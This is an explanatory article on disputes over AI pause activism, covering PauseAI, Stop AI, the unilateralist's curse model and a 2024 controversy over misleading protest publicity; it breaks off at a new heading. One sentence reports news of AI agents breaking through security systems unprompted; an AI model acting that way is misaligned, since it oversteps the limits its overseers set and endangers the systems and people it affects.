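# Reputational worries about AI pause activism and calls for restraint

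## Pause activists, policy insiders and what restraint means

People in the field of AI safety try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction, but they disagree about how to press their case. Many argue for caution from inside AI companies, governments, think tanks and charitable funders. Others, the pause activists, use protests, petitions and lobbying to campaign publicly for a halt to the development of more powerful systems. Insiders have often asked the activists to hold back. They fear that pickets, arrests or frightening slogans will make the whole cause look fringe to the legislators and companies whose trust they need. Activists have agreed to some of these requests and refused others.

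### What a pause would be

In these disputes, a pause means a halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, usually by international agreement, until someone can show that such systems are safe. The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

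Activists have since asked for much more than a six-month pause. PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty between all UN member states and for an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to approve or refuse large training runs and new deployments. Companies could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee that the systems were safe. A system would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act at once, but it also wants a treaty because it accepts that no country or company will hold back for long while its rivals carry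 on.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a threshold set at that level now covers systems that companies already sell. Activists today mostly talk about halting "frontier" development, meaning work on the most capable current systems.

### The activist groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has grown into a network of volunteer chapters in 17 countries, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article from October 2026 that relays reporting by the Guardian. The article also says that sign-ups had quadrupled after news in August and September of AI agents breaking through security systems unprompted.

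The protests are still small. When the organiser behind *One year of PauseAI UK* started spending most of their time on the British chapter, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, and in November hundreds walked to Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

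People who join a PauseAI protest accept the group's code of conduct. They promise to stay non-violent, obey the law, and avoid "actions or statements that may undermine the message or reputation of the movement". So PauseAI itself, not just its critics, is concerned about the movement's reputation.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leader, Holly Elmore, and it also campaigns only within the law. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to research wild animal welfare. According to *AMA*, her team's fundraising thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, she also spent years as an organiser in effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplies much of AI safety's money. So Elmore comes from the same circles as many of the people who would like her to be quieter. PauseAI US says it has founded over 50 local groups across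 25 states.

Stop AI is smaller and far more confrontational. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved with PauseAI, started it in San Francisco in 2024. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces their partnership to a shared interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI would not permit. Elmore told the Fortune reporter Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025.

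Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of work) and the destruction of existing general-purpose models. It uses direct action, meaning protest that obstructs or disrupts its target, such as a blockade or an interrupted event, whether or not it breaks the law. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser explained the plan for a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate and stressed that the group would not work with anyone who intended violence. Stop AI's written proposal contains the same pledge and the claim that a small group could "very easily" stop the technology by repeatedly blocking the doors of offices and data centres. The proposal offers little support for that claim. It relies on a finding that peaceful campaigns which engage 3.5% of a population tend to topple tyrannical governments, which doesn't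 apply to a small group trying to stop an AI company.

A newer British group, Pull the Plug, also favours direct action. It began in January 2026, has about 300 members, and in the autumn broke into a hotel dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Most people who fear the technology have not taken direct action. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, notes the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

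### Insiders and their dependence on access

Insiders here are AI safety people who work through policy organisations, funders, government or AI companies and depend on access and credibility there. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls their approach the "inside game" and credits it with real results, including the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff away from leading labs. Inside the companies, safety researchers won a sizeable share of computing power for their own work.

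None of these people can outvote or outspend an opponent. A think-tank analyst gets a meeting because a legislator's staff expect to learn something reliable, and a safety researcher gets computing time because a manager agrees the work is worth it. The staff and the manager can withdraw these favours without giving a reason. Reputation therefore matters much more to insiders than to a group whose strength is the number of people it can bring out. Relying on goodwill also makes insiders' gains fragile. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and by the time of Transformer's article, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Insiders can take this as proof of how carefully they have to maintain goodwill, while activists will say it was never going to be enough.

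The two camps differ more in method than in aim. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented a treaty that would ban large-scale AI training and set up an international body to monitor it, which is close to what PauseAI marches for. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, once flew a blimp over an AI summit, but it holds no demonstrations and has focused on persuading British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* groups it with the activists but describes its strategy as an inside game.

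### From a protest to a lost meeting

The worry about reputation is a causal claim with four links. Someone who matters to insiders sees or reads about the protest (exposure) and thinks less of the people involved (impression). That person then attributes the protest to AI safety in general rather than to the group that staged it (attribution), and so gives insiders less access or less trust (withdrawal). Attribution and withdrawal together produce reputational spillover, which is harm that one group's conduct does to the standing of its whole cause or of the cause's other members. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht had this in mind when, in a passage that Transformer quotes, he warned that a popular strategy exposes "reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

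Exposure is the easiest link to check, since anyone can count articles and ask legislators' staff what they noticed. For years, there would often have been too little exposure for the rest of the chain to follow. Elmore said in 2024 that her group's protests were often very small, because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". By late 2026, exposure had grown. Even Turkish outlets covered the November march in London, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported on an October rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that was part of a nationwide protest.

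Researchers can also test impressions by showing some people an account of a protest, showing others something neutral, and comparing their opinions. Activists know that the content of their message is a handicap. "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction," one marcher said of the risk from superintelligence, in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Protesters can also make a bad impression by looking too organised. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a hostile commentary on the American site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) alleged astroturfing, which means presenting an organised or funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Matching T-shirts may reassure an observer who feared a rabble but confirm the suspicions of one who expected a stage-managed event. Eastman, who puts the word "protests" in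 quotation marks, may well have disliked the cause already, in which case the march did not lower her opinion of it. The important measure is how much a protest changes people's opinions, which published commentary seldom reveals.

There is some direct evidence that outsiders confuse activist groups with one another, though insiders fear a broader confusion. In April 2026 Goldman introduced PauseAI and Stop AI to Fortune's readers as "two anti-AI groups with similar names". Transformer, a specialist publication, had to amend its own guide after readers from PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI". For the insiders' fear to be justified, outsiders must also link protesters to policy institutes that have never organised a march. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows these groups critically, came close to making that link when she told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction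 by prominent figures such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky can radicalise young followers. But she is a settled opponent, and an undecided legislator may draw finer distinctions. Experiments can also test for this link by asking people who have read about a radical group what they think of a moderate one.

Withdrawal, where legislators stop meeting policy insiders because of the protests, is the hardest effect to detect. Legislators rarely explain why they turned down a meeting, and an insider may never learn that an invitation was being considered. Where governments publish registers of meetings, one could compare the months before and after a notorious protest, but too much else changes in AI politics within a few months for the comparison to settle much. There is weaker evidence that protest has not shut out the protesters themselves. PauseAI UK got 63 British politicians to sign an open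 letter, though they may have been sympathetic from the start.

Because all four links have to hold, the risk from any one protest and any one observer may be small. If each link held half the time, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold in one case out of sixteen. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. An insider could fairly reply that some observers matter more than others, since a single committee chair who stops returning calls can undo a year's work.

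A movement's radical groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is known as the radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can draw attention to a topic so that "all boats rise", or can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if they turn to violence.

### Four requests that go by the name of restraint

When insiders ask for restraint they may be asking for any of four things, which act on different parts of the chain.

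People who call for restraint may want activists to consult others in the field before acting. Their reason is the unilateralist's curse, which means that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens too often, because the most optimistic person can go ahead even if the others disagree. This request concerns who makes the decision and doesn't restrict tone or tactics, so a group could consult widely and then hold a blockade that everyone had agreed to.

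Or they may want activists to claim only what is accurate. A false accusation against a company is wrong even if nobody catches it. It is also a reputational risk, because one error gives the company an excuse to dismiss everything else the activists say.

Looking respectable is a separate matter that depends on slogans, dress and obeying the law, and it can conflict with accuracy. Someone who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone can sound unhinged by saying so, but would mislead people by talking about "responsible innovation" instead. PauseAI aims for both respectability and accuracy in its statement of values, which says that members should be "extra careful to not look crazy" and also that "we do not sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable". These aims are compatible if members deliver an alarming message in a sober manner, but that will not satisfy an insider who objects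 to the message itself.

Finally, insiders may ask activists to distance themselves publicly from more radical groups. Activists usually do this with a distancing statement, which declares that a person or act does not belong to or represent their organisation. In November 2025, PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", so that people would not attribute Stop AI's actions to it. Stop AI similarly promises to condemn anyone who turns violent.

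A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest. PauseAI has adopted a good deal of respectability and separation, but its values and code of conduct contain no promise to seek insiders' agreement before a protest. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "message discipline", which means keeping public statements to agreed, accurate and measured claims. The phrase combines accuracy with consultation ("agreed") and respectability ("measured"), so an activist who resists either of the last two can sound as if she is defending the right to say false things.

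Activists argue that protest can give legislators a reason to act that briefings cannot. A legislator who privately accepts that AI is dangerous has little reason to act while no voter seems to care, and a crowd or a hundred phone calls shows her that some do. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans support a pause, so on this view protest only needs to make existing support visible. Activists also hope to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. Mandatory safety testing looks mild next to a demand to stop altogether. PauseAI US expects to do most of its good by making moderate measures easier to pass, and says of its own demand that "if we fall short and get strong regulation, that's still a better world". It counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them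 so far, which shows that some offices will listen to a protest group, but not that any vote has changed.

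## The proposal to picket OpenAI and the unilateralist's curse

In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a software engineer from Portland, Oregon, who gave his name as Percy, posted a plan on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about AI risk. He would fly to San Francisco in about two weeks and picket OpenAI's headquarters for a week. He hoped to get favourable press coverage that would draw new recruits to the cause. He had not yet chosen a message or demands, and he asked readers for money, a place to stay, contacts and advice.

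Readers voted the post down to a score of about minus 30. Some thought the plan was poor, for reasons that would not apply to a well-run picket. One reader pointed out that if a picket lasts a week and has no fixed hour, supporters will arrive one at a time, find nobody there and leave. Another would not join without a concrete policy demand and some sign that Percy could coordinate other people. A third advised him to form a small working group, choose one message, work out whom he needed to influence, and only then decide whether a protest was the right tactic, a process that might take a few months.

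Others doubted that any picket would help. One reader argued that protest works when the target depends on the protesters, and that OpenAI did not need them for anything. The same reader warned against polarising an issue on which left and right still had much the same fears. A user called Alistair defended the plan, replying that most movements start with one small protest and that a flawed picket would very likely be better than nothing. The reader who had recommended months of planning answered that it might be worse than nothing.

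The moderator who had approved the post explained that Percy could benefit from the feedback. Percy then posted a more concrete version of the plan without addressing the criticism, and the moderator removed it because they didn't want new users to coordinate doubtful plans on the site. The moderator also urged him to be wary of the unilateralist's curse.

A very similar picket went ahead anyway. *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) invited people to OpenAI's headquarters from 1 p.m. on 20 May 2023 for what it called the first protest in history to address AI safety. It was not the first, since PauseAI lists a protest at Google DeepMind in London that began on 19 May. The announcement describes the picket's organisers only as "a group of people who are concerned about AI safety", so it is unclear whether Percy was one of them. PauseAI lists 14 protests between 19 May and 1 November, two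 of which were not officially its own.

### Stewart's question about direct action

That same spring Alistair Stewart, a master's student at University College London and very probably the Alistair who had defended Percy, raised a broader question in *Alistair's Shortform*, his thread of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked why people were not using direct action to win a pause. He listed possible tactics, most of them from the British climate movement: pickets, slow marches, roadblocks, strikes by AI developers, office occupations, vandalism for show, and sabotage of computing infrastructure. He argued that disruption brings publicity and moral outrage, which force companies and governments to think about something they had been ignoring. He said this could shift the Overton window and eventually lead governments to impose a moratorium.

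The list runs from lawful pickets to serious crimes, and a good objection to sabotage may not apply to a picket. The commenter who replied chose a hypothetical case in between, in which many LessWrong users each consider whether to blockade OpenAI's offices while shouting that AI will kill everyone. Most decide against it because they foresee serious harm, but a small minority disagrees and goes ahead. The commenter called this a unilateralist's curse and recommended coordinating with a larger group and listening to other people's arguments before acting.

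Stewart had at first taken the phrase to mean that one conscientious government might pause while worse ones carried on. PauseAI answers that separate objection by asking for a treaty.

The commenter worried that OpenAI's engineers might turn hostile to safety work, that the issue might become polarised, and that the public might get an inaccurate picture of the problem, focused on killer robots and the Terminator. The commenter also worried that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, might look crazy. Only this last worry is strictly about reputation. A false picture of the danger could lead governments to regulate the wrong thing even if nobody thought any less of the people working on it.

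### Whether a picket hardens laboratory staff

The fear about OpenAI's engineers had already come up in Percy's thread. One reader argued that protest pits two groups against each other. If outsiders push OpenAI's staff to take a side on AI development, this reader said, the staff will support it and then be less open to cooperating on safety. The reader preferred to work behind the scenes, as ARC Evals, a group that tested AI companies' models for dangerous abilities, was then doing. Others wanted a gentler tone in writing as well as at protests. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) called for more empathy and "less vilification of OpenAI".

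OpenAI's staff would almost certainly see the picket, because they would walk past it, but it is doubtful that they would attribute it to safety researchers. An engineer who knows the company's safety researchers personally can distinguish them from the protesters far more easily than a legislator can. However, Percy was recruiting on a forum that many safety researchers read, so the connection would have had some basis.

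Alistair replied that forcing people to choose a side is a principle of non-violent direct action. That doesn't really answer the objection that the staff would choose the wrong side. He could have said that the people who matter are the undecided public, and that a picket might win them over while alienating the engineers. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much the engineers' goodwill mattered. In 2023 there was a case that it mattered a lot, since they were building the most capable models and could decide each day how seriously to take a safety colleague's request.

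PauseAI's *Organizing a protest* assures organisers that there is no "backfire" effect unless a protest is violent. Even if that is true of the general public, it is a poor guide to how employees of the targeted company will react, because they have a salary and a professional identity to defend.

The organisers of the May picket seem to have thought about this. In their announcement, they expressed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and staff, and called the company well placed to take responsibility and support a pause. An engineer could read that without feeling accused. If hardening is mostly a response to insult, a respectful tone removes much of the risk without requiring the activists to give up the protest.

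Nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's staff before and after a picket, so the argument remains a plausible guess about psychology. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that, years later, former employees of AI labs joined a march of nearly 200 people past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Evidently protest had not alienated everyone who had worked at a lab. But people who have left are the least likely to have hardened their views, so their presence is weak evidence about those who stayed.

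### The arithmetic of acting alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, based their account on a problem with auctions that Armstrong (2016) also explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. In the same way, the person who acts alone for the common good tends to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

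In their model, N people can each carry out an action whose true value to everyone is V, whoever does it. Nobody knows V. Each person sees V plus a random error, and acts if the resulting estimate is positive. The errors are independent of one another and average zero, and σ is their typical size (the standard deviation). If they follow a normal distribution, one person holds back with probability Φ(−V/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The action fails to happen only if all N people hold back, so:

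P(action) = 1 − Φ(−V/σ)^N

The table shows how often someone goes ahead with an action that does more harm than good.

| True value of the action | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = −σ/2 (mildly harmful) | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| V = −σ | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| V = −2σ (very harmful) | 2% | 11% | 21% |

In the middle row, any one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58% with five people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased towards action, so an activist need not take a warning about the curse as an insult.

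The chance of a harmful action depends on how large the harm is compared with people's uncertainty about it. In 2023 that uncertainty was considerable. *Go Mobilize*, an analysis of European protests against genetically modified food, noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work. Better information would have helped a great deal. If five people could halve their typical error, the chance of a harmful action would fall from 58% to 11% (the middle and bottom rows of the table).

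Voting helps even more. If the same five people vote when V = −σ, they make the wrong choice only when at least three of them make the mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. If they act on the average of their estimates, they choose wrongly about 1% of the time.

A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, since only then does that person's decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make people in an example where V is as uncertain as the errors. With two people, each should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54σ, and with four the threshold rises to σ. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses earlier work on voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that rational altruists would not act on their raw estimates, though they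 would still do far better with a majority vote.

Percy could have reasoned this way from other people's inaction, but it was weak evidence that a picket would do harm, much weaker than the hostile votes and comments. He was not the only person with the idea, since a user of the Effective Altruism Forum also suggested protests at AI companies' headquarters, in *Why aren’t we protesting AI acceleration in the street?* If many others had considered a picket and stayed at home, perhaps they knew something he didn't. However, the model assumes that acting requires no sacrifice, while a real picket requires a flight and a week's holiday, and possibly causes some embarrassment. Many people who would have welcomed a picket did not want to join one.

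### What happens when anyone can say no

Now suppose the action is good, with V = +σ, and any of the five people can block it. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will block it. This is the same calculation as before with the sign reversed. If each could act alone instead, at least one would almost certainly go ahead, which is the right result in this case.

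Bostrom and colleagues count this kind of blocking as part of the same curse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may come from an honest but mistaken view of the common good.

On this model, insiders who appeal to the curse can reasonably ask activists not to protest if most well-informed people think it would do harm. Asking them not to protest if any respected person objects would give everyone a veto, which in the worked example would stop more than half of all good protests. The model also doesn't show whether a particular protest is good or bad, so a person who cites it still has to explain why V is likely to be negative, as the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum did by listing harms.

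LessWrong's treatment of Percy combined elements of a vote and a veto. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) discusses karma, the score that readers' votes give a post, as a possible check on people who act alone. The low score on Percy's first post was roughly a majority vote against the picket. One moderator decided to take down his second post, although the vote on the first gave that decision some support. A reader of Davis's post pointed out that a low score doesn't undo harm that has already happened, but that people do learn from the scores on one another's posts. The score on Percy's post could not stop anyone from picketing OpenAI.

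### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. It applies to people acting for the common good who could each carry out or block something alone. Under the principle, each person should become less likely to do so, to the point where the group would act neither too often nor too rarely if everyone followed the same policy.

They suggest several ways to do this. People can share their information and reasoning, or correct their own estimates as described above. If they still disagree, they can keep their opinions but let the group decide what happens, an approach summarized as "comply in action, defy in thought." The group might defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a vote among those able to act. When a vote is impractical, each person can imagine one and go ahead only if a majority would probably approve. Even a rule that nobody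 is likely to adopt, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the extra risk that comes from having many people able to act, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the worked example, it would bring the error back down to 16%.

One of their examples of success is a research pause. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. Pause activists could cite this precedent, because a single AI company that believes its next model is safe can train it even if its rivals and the public disagree. If the curse is a reason for Percy not to picket, it is also a reason for the company to wait, since the company could make an honest error and also has a commercial motive to go ahead.

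The paper concedes that following the principle in the past might not have made things better, since much of what people now regard as progress was started by mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. If he had followed an imagined vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet, though a vote that included the wider public might have come out differently.

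*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes much more of this concession, adding Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others to the list of people who did well to act alone. The essay argues that people already have strong reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the risk of losing funding or promotion. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to specific harms rather than a general rule of deference. The historical examples are weaker than they look, because people remember dissenters who turned out to be right, as Bostrom and colleagues note, and forget many who were wrong. Tubman's case also falls outside the model, which assumes a shared aim, because her aim was different from the slaveholders'.

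The point about existing pressure is harder to dismiss. The 2016 paper accepts in principle that if a group already leans against acting alone, more conformity makes matters worse. AI safety may be such a group when it comes to protest. Percy's reception fits Elmore's remark that people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting. If few people are willing to organise even good protests, a norm that discourages them further will do more harm than the curse.

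### Does protest fit the model?

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone involved wants the same thing and disagrees only about what will work. One reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* thought that effective altruists come closer to this than most groups, because a similar idea of the common good drew them in. Percy and his critics all feared human extinction, but they did not all stand to lose the same things. If a picket spoils a relationship with OpenAI, it first hurts the people whose work depends on that relationship. An activist loses little of that kind, and gains friends and a sense of purpose by taking part. So each side has a reason to misjudge the common good in its own favour.

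The number of critics matters only if they formed their opinions independently. Suppose a picket is equally likely to be worth +σ or −σ, and five independent people judge it, one in favour and four against. The odds that it is harmful are then about 150 to 1. But if all four opponents took their view from the same respected writer, they count as one judge against one supporter, and the odds are even. Another reader of the same essay illustrated this with a religion whose followers, 90% of the population, get their opinions from a single guru. Whatever the guru dislikes looks "unilateral", even if the other 10% follow many different gurus and all agree that he is wrong.

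LessWrong users read many of the same authors and can see one another's comments before they vote. But Percy's critics gave varied reasons, from bad logistics to a lack of leverage, which suggests that they were not just repeating each other. Their errors are probably partly correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is one half, the chance that at least one of five takes the harmful action falls from 58% to 41%, and the chance that a majority vote gets it wrong rises from 3% to 11%. The curse is then milder than in the original model and voting is a less reliable safeguard, but voting is still much better than acting alone.

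The curse is also less serious when people can undo what they have done. A picket is easy to stop, but its effect on how the public first hears about AI risk may be hard to undo. This was the commenter's best reason for special care in 2023, when a first protest could set the tone for later ones. That reason is much weaker against a protest today. Within six months of the picket at OpenAI there had been a dozen more, and no single small demonstration could now define the cause. A violent act, or a false accusation that newspapers repeat for years, could still do lasting damage.

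When the commenter said that most LessWrong users would oppose a blockade, Stewart replied, perhaps by a slip, as though the majority were "OpenAI people". Employees of an AI company are well placed to know how their colleagues would react to a picket, but they are also judging a protest against their own livelihood. Suppose this leads each of them to undervalue the protest by σ, the standard deviation of their individual errors. A protest that is really worth +σ would then look worthless to them on average, and a majority vote of five employees would reject it half the time. Without the bias, they would reject it about 3% of the time. A larger panel of employees would do no better, because voting cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not a bias they share.

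Bostrom and colleagues left open who should have a vote. They saw reasons to include everyone affected by the action and to exclude anyone who would ignore the result. The second reason counts against giving AI companies' staff a vote, because their employers do not offer to be bound by a vote on whether to train the next model. But the people who could organise a picket are also a skewed group, since people who think protests are harmful seldom learn how to run them. A sensible organiser would ask employees how their colleagues are likely to react, treat the answers as evidence, and leave the decision to people with less of a stake in it.

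### The comparison with fossil-fuel companies

Stewart asked the commenter whether the same warning would apply to direct action against fossil-fuel companies. He thought AI was, if anything, the more promising target. A worldwide moratorium on AI development seemed to him easier to win than one on new fossil-fuel licences, because there was arguably less to lose and AI companies were fewer and, at least for the moment, less powerful.

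The commenter replied that climate protest was less subject to the unilateralist's curse, for three reasons. Experts and political leaders widely agreed that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is bad, but not that AI might cause human extinction. There had already been so many climate protests that another was unlikely to do serious damage. And a badly designed climate policy often still reduces emissions somewhat, while a badly designed AI policy might not reduce the danger at all. The commenter was unsure whether direct action on AI would be a good idea but leaned against it.

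Stewart responded to the point about expert agreement by arguing that people need not believe AI will cause extinction to want a moratorium, since advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe in other ways. He also cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. His first point is sound, but the survey is weak support. People who choose to research AI risk are more likely than other experts to think the risk is high, and 44 researchers are too few to show agreement comparable to the consensus on carbon dioxide.

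He replied to the worry about bad policy that it was "an argument for competent political solutions, not no political solutions". That is fair, but picketers have little control over which kind they get. They can show that people want something done about AI, but legislators then decide what to do, perhaps on the advice of the insiders whose access the protest was thought to endanger.

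## Two disputes over the accuracy of protesters' claims

In 2023, one worry about direct action was that it might misinform the public about the danger from AI. By the end of 2024, activists had published two statements that people on their own side called misleading or false. One was about OpenAI's work for the American military, and the other was about the probability of human extinction.

### The Pentagon protest of February 2024

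Holly Elmore had been planning a general protest at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters when the company's dealings with the military became news. According to PauseAI's publicity (2024), on 10 January OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the list of uses its policy prohibited, without announcing the change. A week later TIME magazine reported that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore then added a "small ask", a specific demand tied to the news, to the protest's "big ask" of a pause. She wanted OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and refuse all military clients.

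Holly Elmore's draft press release accused OpenAI of changing its charter, which sets out its mission. The document that had changed was its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with its public products. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she explained that she had quoted the charter early in the draft and then started calling both documents the charter, in writing and aloud. She half convinced herself that OpenAI had gone back on its guiding principles, and her volunteer proofreaders missed the mistake. When she noticed it shortly before the protest, she spent hours tracking down where she had made the claim and who might have repeated it. She corrected the word, added a note admitting the error, and told the protesters' group chat that the true story was much less bad, but she could not reach people who had only seen a flyer.

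The corrected announcement still put the deleted ban next to the news about the Pentagon and concluded that nobody could trust OpenAI if its "ethical and safety boundaries can be revised out of convenience". The protest went ahead on 12 February.

The next day Mikhail Samin, who had attended and ran a website arguing for an AI moratorium, published a long complaint. Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* ("EA" means effective altruist), accepted that the charter error was honest and that Elmore had fixed it. He objected that the rest of the publicity omitted two things OpenAI had announced, a collaboration on open-source cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussions about how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons or harm people. Samin added that the policy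 covered only the public service, so as far as he knew, the old wording had never prevented a separate contract with the Pentagon for any purpose.

Samin had some evidence that people had misunderstood what the work was. Three participants he spoke to the next day were surprised to learn the details. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come to protest against military uses of AI that they thought might be helping Israel. A housemate no longer wanted to go after hearing the details. These are only a handful of people, all reported by Samin, but a lawyer who posted as Jason reached the same view from the announcement's text alone. He pointed to the word "Then", which linked a sentence about harmful and warlike uses to the sentence about the Pentagon, and thought most readers would assume traditional military work. He thought it made no difference whether the announcement said "charter"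 or "usage policy".

Samin's claim about the old policy is less certain. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, supported it by arguing that terms of service bind a company's users and are rarely a promise by the company. He said LessWrong sometimes exempts people from its own limits. But a published ban also gives the public some idea of what business a company is willing to do, and OpenAI dropped this one a week before the news of a military client, so activists could fairly ask why. The announcement went further and implied, without offering evidence, that the motive was convenience.

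### What Elmore admitted and what she disputed

Elmore at first thought Samin was still complaining about the word "charter". After Jason explained the problem, she blamed the curse of knowledge: she knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the text. It had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved weapons. In her hurry, she had also corrected the charter mistake but left in the accusation of hypocrisy. She conceded to Habryka that the accusation had depended on that mistake and that she should have removed it.

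She did not think the kind of work mattered much, because she opposed all military work and saw cybersecurity as "a foot in the door". She also said a flyer has little room for qualifications. Above all, she denied meaning to mislead anyone.

The evidence about intent is mostly private messages. Samin says that on 31 January he told Elmore the phrase about taking the Pentagon as a client sounded to him like help with offensive operations and might mislead people without the context. By his account, she asked how to anticipate such misunderstandings and said she would not say anything technically false. Elmore recalled telling him, a few weeks before the protest, that she had made her decisions and did not need more of his input. He says she sent no such message. Another commenter, Lucie Philippon, thought a misunderstanding more likely than a lie.

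The warning, as Samin quotes it, describes the misreading he later found among protesters. But he began it by saying that his English might be at fault, and Elmore thought he was asking for more detail than her publicity had room for. She had good reason to test the text on a stranger, but the exchange doesn't show that she set out to deceive anyone. Jason urged Samin to write "misleading" instead of "deceptive", because "deceptive" implies intent.

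Samin instead made the accusation more personal. His post originally blamed the community as a whole and did not name Elmore. The web address of the LessWrong copy apparently preserves an earlier title, *EA community needs mechanisms to avoid deceptive messaging*. After Elmore commented publicly and he reread their messages, he added her name and changed the title to accuse one person. He also withdrew a claim that one of the organisers was a high-status member of the effective altruism community whom others might be afraid to criticise. Readers had told him that this could mislead, because many in the community disagreed with the organisers' strategies.

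Samin wanted the community to develop ways to prevent such mistakes and stronger norms about consulting others rather than acting alone. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval. She promised to hold it to her own standards of accuracy and to have her first employee check all its communications. A commenter called JWS asked whether Samin wanted a central body to scan every press release, and said that communities already enforced their norms through public argument. Samin answered that outside fact-checkers might be enough.

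More consultation within the movement might not have helped. Elmore's proofreaders knew the issue too well to spot the problem, and she had already heard Samin's objection. She needed a reader who knew nothing about the subject. In the discussion of *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Jason suggested testing drafts on different parts of the intended audience and asking what true, one-sentence reply from an opponent would make readers feel misled. OpenAI could have replied that it was working on cybersecurity and talking about preventing veterans' suicides. Organisers could run both checks in an afternoon without giving anyone a veto over the protest.

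### Stop AI's figure of 99 per cent

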